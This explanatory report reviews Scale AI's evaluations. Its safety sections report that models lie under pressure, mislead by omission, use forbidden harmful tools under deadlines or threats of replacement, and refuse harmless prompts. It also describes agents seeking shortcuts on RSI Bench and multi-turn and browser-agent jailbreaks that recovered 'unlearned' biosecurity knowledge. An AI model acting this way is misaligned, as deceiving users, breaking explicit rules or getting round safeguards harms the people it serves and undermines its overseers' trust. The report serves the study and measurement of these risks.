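A high score is good evidence that a model can answer difficult academic questions with known answers, as long as it has not seen the questions before. Errors in the answer key limit how high a model can score by answering correctly. If 15.4% of the answers in the key were wrong and models never matched them, the highest possible score would be 84.6%, and a model scoring 74.2% would have solved about 88% of the questions with correct answers in the key. Expert disagreement gives only a rough estimate of how many answers are wrong, but score differences between models near the top may already reflect errors in the key more than differences in ability. A score close to 100% on the uncorrected exam would be suspicious, because the model would have to reproduce the key's mistakes.

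A model can also reach the correct answer through bad reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions from three leading models and found that 24 of the 154 with the right answer (about 16%) contained a false step, though HLE gives all 24 full marks.

A high score also doesn't show that a model is reliable on easy tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models simple tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture had no steam rising from them. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to succeed every time across repeated attempts and closely related tasks, their average fell to 85.8%. Most of the remaining errors involved reading images.

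HLE's makers say that a high score would not by itself show that a model can do research on its own. AI systems have since contributed to original mathematics, including formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. We know they can do this from the mathematics they helped produce, not from HLE, which only asks questions that someone has already answered.

Scale has built other tests for skills that HLE largely misses. MultiChallenge tests whether a model keeps track of instructions and earlier details over a long conversation. EnigmaEval uses puzzles from puzzle competitions, and part of the task is working out what each puzzle requires. PRBench uses experts' checklists to grade answers to realistic questions in law and finance.

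### SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro tests whether a model can fix bugs and add features in real software. The model gets a codebase and a description of the task, then edits the code. To pass, the edited code has to satisfy tests that the original code failed, without breaking anything that already worked. People rewrote the task descriptions to include details the tests depend on, so that a reasonable solution would not fail because of an unstated requirement.

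Deng, Da and colleagues at Scale introduced the benchmark in September 2025 with 1,865 tasks, in three sets:

- 731 public tasks from 11 open-source projects;
- 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects, which Scale does not publish;
- 276 tasks from 18 private codebases belonging to start-ups, for which Scale publishes only the results.

Scale chose open-source projects with licences that require anyone who distributes modified versions to share their code, hoping to discourage AI developers from training on them, but a licence cannot stop them. The start-ups' code offers better protection because it was never public. In the first tests, GPT-5 solved about 23% of the public tasks and 15% of the start-up tasks. The gap might come from contamination, but the start-ups' code may also be harder to work with. Unlike with GSM1k and GSM8k, Scale did not match the two sets for difficulty.

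In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark it had helped create, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It had found signs that leading models had seen some of the older benchmark's problems and solutions in training. It had also audited 138 problems that its models often failed, and found that at least 59% had tests that would reject working solutions. As with HLE, selecting the questions that strong models keep failing yields a high share of faulty ones.

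OpenAI considered SWE-Bench Pro the better option when it recommended it, but the benchmark may have the same faults, since it also relies on automatic tests and publishes a large share of its tasks. Code can also pass the tests without being good enough for a project to want to keep it. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis was using other coding tests in its index, including FrontierCode 2.0, which grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would accept it.

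### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, another joint project with CAIS, tests whether AI agents can complete paid freelance work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects in areas such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis. Each project has a client's brief, any files the client supplied and a human professional's finished work. The professionals took about 29 hours per project on average, although half the projects took less than 12.

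An agent gets the same brief and files as the professional. Human evaluators compare the two pieces of work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects where they decide the client would. An agent gets no credit for finishing most of a project, which makes sense if the client would still have to hire someone to complete it.

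The best agent in the first test, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. Many of the failures were basic, such as damaged files, missing parts or work of plainly unprofessional quality. That result is more than a year old, so it is not a reliable measure of the agents of late 2026.

The index leaves out remote projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, so even a high automation rate would not mean that AI could replace freelancers in general. Each agent also has to match finished professional work, a standard that human freelancers do not always meet.

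### RSI Bench

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems would improve the process that builds them, so that each generation helps to produce a better one. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2 December 2026) presented Scale's test of some of the skills involved. The test has 45 tasks from AI research and development, such as choosing training data, designing a model or making it run more efficiently.

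Each task starts with a method that already works. The agent can change it, run experiments and check its progress, using up to 12 hours of computing time on an H100, a chip widely used for AI. Scale then tests the result on a hidden test. The agent's score is the share of the gap between the starting result and the best possible result that it closed, and is negative if it made the method worse. In one task, the starting method solves 11% of problems, 89 points short of a perfect result. An agent that reaches 74% has gained 63 points, so it scores 63/89, or 71%.

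Scale gave 13 models three attempts at each task and averaged the results. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 29.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4%. Agents made real progress on infrastructure and on post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves. They did much worse on pre-training, in which a model first learns from a large amount of data, with none averaging more than 6.2%. Yi and Gosai reported that agents often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts.

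Yi and Gosai concluded that recursive self-improvement has not arrived, because a system capable of it would at least have to be good at small, well-defined research tasks like these. The results show that current agents are far from perfect at such tasks when they work alone on a small budget, but the wider conclusion does not follow from the scores.

It is hard to say whether 6.2% is poor, because Yi and Gosai give no scores for human researchers on the same tasks. They also acknowledge that the best possible score may be out of reach for anyone. For some tasks, that score is a loss of zero, which would mean the model makes no prediction errors. No model can predict ordinary text perfectly, so if the pre-training tasks are scored this way, even an excellent researcher might close only a small part of the gap.

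Scale also accepted only tasks that leading models still did poorly on, which keeps scores low, as the same kind of filter did for HLE. Averaging three attempts may understate what agents could contribute in practice, because a company can run many attempts and keep the best one. AI could also speed up its own development while people still choose the research direction and do the parts that agents do badly. Testing for that would require measuring how much faster a company improves its models with AI's help, and whether that speedup grows from one generation of models to the next.

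## What has the lab found about misuse, honesty and dangerous behaviour?

The lab's capability tests measure how well models do useful work. Its safety studies test whether a model has knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, whether it will share that knowledge, whether its statements match its beliefs, and whether it will break a rule to finish a task. The earliest results date from 2024 and cover models that newer ones have long surpassed.

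### Testing for dangerous knowledge, and trying to remove it

In 2024 developers mostly tested their models for dangerous knowledge in private, so other researchers could not build on the results. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), written by academics and consultants brought together by CAIS and Scale. Its four-option multiple-choice questions cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and cost more than $200,000 to write. An early version had 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) puts the public set at 3,668.

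The test measures dangerous knowledge indirectly, because questions about how to make a weapon would be dangerous to publish. The experts instead asked about knowledge that comes before the dangerous part, is closely related to it or is one component of it. They also withheld 122 biology questions they judged too sensitive to release. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the sensitive ones.

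A low score is more informative than a high one. A model that does badly probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker much, but one that does well may still be unable to put the facts together into a working plan, which multiple-choice questions do not test.

Li and colleagues also tried to make models forget the material, using a method they called CUT and later renamed RMU. As a model reads, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. RMU retrains the model with two goals:

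- on hazardous text, shift the activations in the direction that separates a novice from an expert;
- on ordinary text from Wikipedia, keep the activations close to what they were before.

Training minimises L = L_forget + α · L_retain, where L_forget measures how far the model is from the forgetting goal and L_retain measures how far it is from the goal of keeping its general knowledge. A larger α preserves more general knowledge but leads to less forgetting.

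RMU lowered the biology score of Yi-34B, an open model, from 76.3% to 30.9% and its cybersecurity score from 45.8% to 29.2%. Guessing would give 25%. Its score on MMLU, a general academic test, fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%. However, in a smaller model RMU also removed much of the introductory virology and computer security knowledge that students and defenders need.

RMU hid at least some of the biosecurity knowledge it was meant to remove. Li and colleagues reported that an automated attack failed to recover the answers from the retrained Yi-34B, but they tried it on only two questions. Five months later, a second study from the lab, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), found that people could recover biosecurity knowledge from a model treated with RMU.

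Researchers still use WMDP to compare methods for removing knowledge from models. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes a method that lowers the scores of two small models further than RMU does. But RMU had also brought scores close to the level expected from guessing, so a low score alone is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

### FORTRESS

Models soon knew enough that what they would tell users became a more pressing question. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored at the 94th percentile of expert virologists on a separate test. GPT-4o had reached the 53rd percentile a few months earlier.

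FORTRESS measures how well a model's safeguards hold up when someone tries to get round them. Its public set has 500 harmful prompts on weapons, political violence and crime, written by experienced red-teamers, and each is paired with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. For example, one harmful prompt asks for an updated version of a famous 1950 robbery in Boston, including how the thieves would disable modern security systems, while the harmless version asks only for an account of the robbery.

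For every harmful prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the answer contains specific, usable help. Three models answer each question, and the majority answer counts. A response with three yeses out of five questions scores 60. The model's risk score is its average over all the harmful prompts. Its over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts it declines to answer, and lower is better for both scores.

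Without the second score, a model that refused everything would look perfect. Scale Labs' *Fortress* gives results for the public and private prompts combined, more than 1,010 harmful prompts in all:

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1 |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 24.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.4 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o | 47.2 | 1.7 |
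| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 61.7 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5 |

Models with low risk scores tend to refuse more harmless requests, but developers can reduce risk and unnecessary refusals at once. Claude Opus 4 gave less harmful help than Claude 3.5 Haiku and refused far fewer harmless requests.

Newer models tend to do better on risk, but not all. By autumn 2026 the lowest (best) risk score on Scale AI's leaderboard was 5.8, less than half Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Meta's Muse Spark and a version of Claude Opus 4.6 both scored above 20, worse than o3.

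A model that scores well also does little to stop an attacker who can switch to another company's model. When Knight and colleagues took the most harmful response to each public prompt from among 26 models, the combined risk score was 89, higher than any single model's.

The judges agreed with human graders about 89% of the time, but all three judge models also appear in the rankings. A bigger problem is that the risk score measures how much specific help a response contains, not whether that help is correct or would make an attack more likely to succeed. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that their red-teamers lacked real attackers' specialist knowledge, so a confident but useless answer could score as dangerous.

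The original prompts were also built around US and international law. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to South Korea with *ROK-FORTRESS*, a set of 1,235 tasks. It varies the language and the national setting separately, so researchers can tell whether a safeguard fails because a request is in Korean or because it concerns Korea.

### Where refusals break down

Every FORTRESS prompt is a single message to a chatbot, and three other studies from the lab suggest that testing only single messages understates the risk. One is the 2024 study that recovered the "forgotten" knowledge, known as MHJ after its dataset of multi-turn human jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. The study tested human attackers and six automated attacks against four defences. Defences that withstood automated single-message attacks often failed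 against people who could send several messages, and the team collected 537 conversations in which the jailbreak succeeded.

BrowserART, by Kumar, Lau and colleagues, found that models that refused a harmful request in chat often did not refuse it when operating a web browser. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that GPT-4o complied with 12% of the requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent, with no jailbreak in either case.

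*Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025) found that language models could act as red-teamers by finding weaknesses in other models. This makes testing cheaper, as the lab had hoped when it was founded, but attackers can use models in the same way.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models. The gap between chat and agent behaviour still matters when interpreting FORTRESS scores, because a score of 5.8 in chat does not show how the same model behaves with a browser.

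### How MASK tells a lie from a mistake

Tests of "truthfulness" usually check whether a model's answers are correct, so a model can score higher by knowing more without being more honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure honesty separately in *The MASK Benchmark*, a joint project of CAIS and Scale. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the speaker believes, made to get someone else to accept it as true.

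Whether language models have beliefs is a matter of dispute. MASK treats a belief as an answer that a model gives consistently when it has no reason to say anything else. The test has three steps:

1. Ask the model a factual question neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no facts, also ask two related questions to see whether the answers fit together.
2. Put the model in a situation that rewards a false answer, such as writing publicity for a company with something to hide.
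3. Have another model extract the claim from each response, then compare the claim made under pressure with the belief.

Suppose a bridge opened in 1931, and a tourist office wants to celebrate the bridge's centenary in 2026. Model A gives the opening year as 1931 when asked neutrally but writes 1926 in the office's brochure, which is a lie. Model B gives 1926 both times, so MASK counts it as honest but inaccurate, because its answer matches its belief. If Model C writes only that the bridge is very old, MASK records an evasion.

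The full test has 1,500 examples, 500 of them private. In results published in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often among ten leading models, in 26.6% of cases, and Grok 2 most often, in 63.0%. No model was openly honest more than 46% of the time. Cases counted as neither honest nor lies were evasions or had no clear belief to compare.

Ren and colleagues then compared 27 models trained with different amounts of computing power. Models trained with more tended to be much more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The honesty result is good evidence that scale alone does not make models honest, but weaker evidence that it makes them less honest, because smaller models more often contradict themselves when asked neutrally. MASK then records no belief and therefore no lie, so some of the small models' apparent honesty may just be inconsistency.

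The automatic marking seems fairly reliable, since it matched people's labels in 86.4% of 150 sampled cases. The team also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside the role it had been playing, whether its answer had been true. Its replies matched the test's result 83.6% of the time.

Some of what MASK counts as lying may not be lying. In some examples the model deceives the user, but in others the user asks for false material to mislead somebody else. About half of the disinformation prompts ask for this outright. Helping with such a deception is a serious fault, but it is closer to the misuse that FORTRESS tests than to lying to the user.

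Scale Labs' *MASK* ranks models by the share of private examples on which they do not lie, and newer models score far better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82% with extended reasoning, its successor Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95%, and the best models reach about 96%. Such a large gain between successive models suggests that training can reduce lying under pressure, at least in situations like these.

The score counts evasions and unclear beliefs as not lying, so a score of 96% does not mean that a model told the truth 96% of the time. These made up roughly 25% to 35% of responses, so the highest-scoring models may have openly told the truth in only about two thirds of cases. In a discussion of *The MASK Benchmark* on the forum LessWrong, one of its creators defended this choice because a model that always evades has told no lies, but acknowledged that the test also records misleading omissions as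 evasions. A model could therefore improve its score by learning to mislead people by omission.

### Would a model use a forbidden tool?

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests what a model would do if it had dangerous abilities. It gives models simulated jobs in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (behaviour such as copying itself or acquiring resources without permission). The tools in these simulations have no real effect.

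In each scenario, the model has a task and two tools for it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid using the harmful tool and explain the damage it would do. The safe tool fails every time, with an error message about a fault elsewhere in the system. The model can keep trying the safe tool, give up or use the harmful one.

If it holds out, it receives up to 12 messages that put it under growing pressure. Each run uses one of six kinds of pressure:

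- a deadline;
- financial losses;
- a shortage of computing power or other resources;
- a threat to replace the model or restrict it;
- an offer of more authority;
- a hint that nobody is checking.

The senders also become more senior, from automated notices up to company executives. Combining 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure gives 5,874 tasks. A model fails a task if it uses the forbidden tool at any point.

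| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

The last column is the most worrying. The researchers changed only the tool's name and kept the warning and the description of the damage, but the average failure rate rose by 17 points. Some models seem to have responded more to alarming words in the name than to the damage described. When asked, the models identified the tool as forbidden in more than 99% of cases, so failure to recognise the rule does not explain the results.

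The effect of pressure is harder to isolate. A run without pressure lasts up to 12 turns, while one under pressure can last 156. A model under pressure therefore has many more chances to fail and sees the safe tool break many more times. A fairer comparison would include equally long runs with neutral messages. Over 90% of GPT-4o's forbidden choices came immediately after a pressure message, which is some evidence that the pressure itself mattered.

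Sehwag and colleagues did not check whether models that fail these tests also misbehave in real use. Their behaviour could differ because a real agent can usually ask a person for help, while a model that gives up in the test just gets another message demanding results. A model may also suspect that it is being tested and act more carefully, or treat the harmful tool as part of a game. Language models wrote the scenarios, and the MASK team had avoided machine-written prompts partly because they can look like tests. Scale had 54 reviewers check the scenarios for realism, but a model may notice different clues than a person does.

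The failure rates are therefore best used to compare how firmly models keep to an explicit rule, not to predict how often they would break one at work. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table does not describe agents from late 2026.

### Governments as users

Scale has sought government customers for its testing as well as its data. In February 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave it a contract to develop ways of testing language models for military use.

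A year later, Scale agreed to develop tests with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that studied the risks of advanced models. Scale said developers could volunteer to have it test a model once, then choose whether to share the results with similar institutes in other countries. The government would not have to build its own testing operation, but it would rely on a company that sells data to the developers it tests. The announcement cited WMDP, BrowserART and MHJ as evidence of the lab's expertise, but suggested mathematics, reasoning and coding as subjects for the new tests.

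In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. It is unclear whether the joint tests were ever used.

In November 2026, Scale and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) introduced SG-LegalClarify, a test of whether models can apply Singapore law and notice when they lack a relevant fact. Lawyers wrote 1,100 questions and left essential facts out of 760 of them (Sehwag, 2026, *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*). Each incomplete question also has a complete version, for a total of 1,860 scenarios. For example, someone who asks about the penalty for speeding may not say what they were driving or how fast. The model can put questions to a simulated user before it answers.

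Without web search, the 19 models met an average of 53.8% of the mandatory marking criteria, and the best met 69.8%. They asked no questions in about 39% of the scenarios with missing facts. Even when models with web search asked about every missing fact, they reached the right conclusion only 55.6% of the time. A panel of three models marked the answers, so the percentages depend partly on how well those models judge legal answers. SG-LegalClarify tests reliability more than danger, but a confident wrong answer about the law can do harm even when the user means no harm.

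Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, has told Congress that the United States is in a race with China over military AI. In January 2025 he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America "must win the AI war". He has also urged the government to test AI systems before relying on them, a service Scale sells.

Scale also sells military AI. In November 2024 it announced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 adapted for tasks such as planning operations. Scale's advertising showed the model answering a question about which bombs to use on a building, and weapons experts told the Intercept that the advice was worthless. Scale replied that it only meant the example to show that a model adapted for defence could answer military questions.
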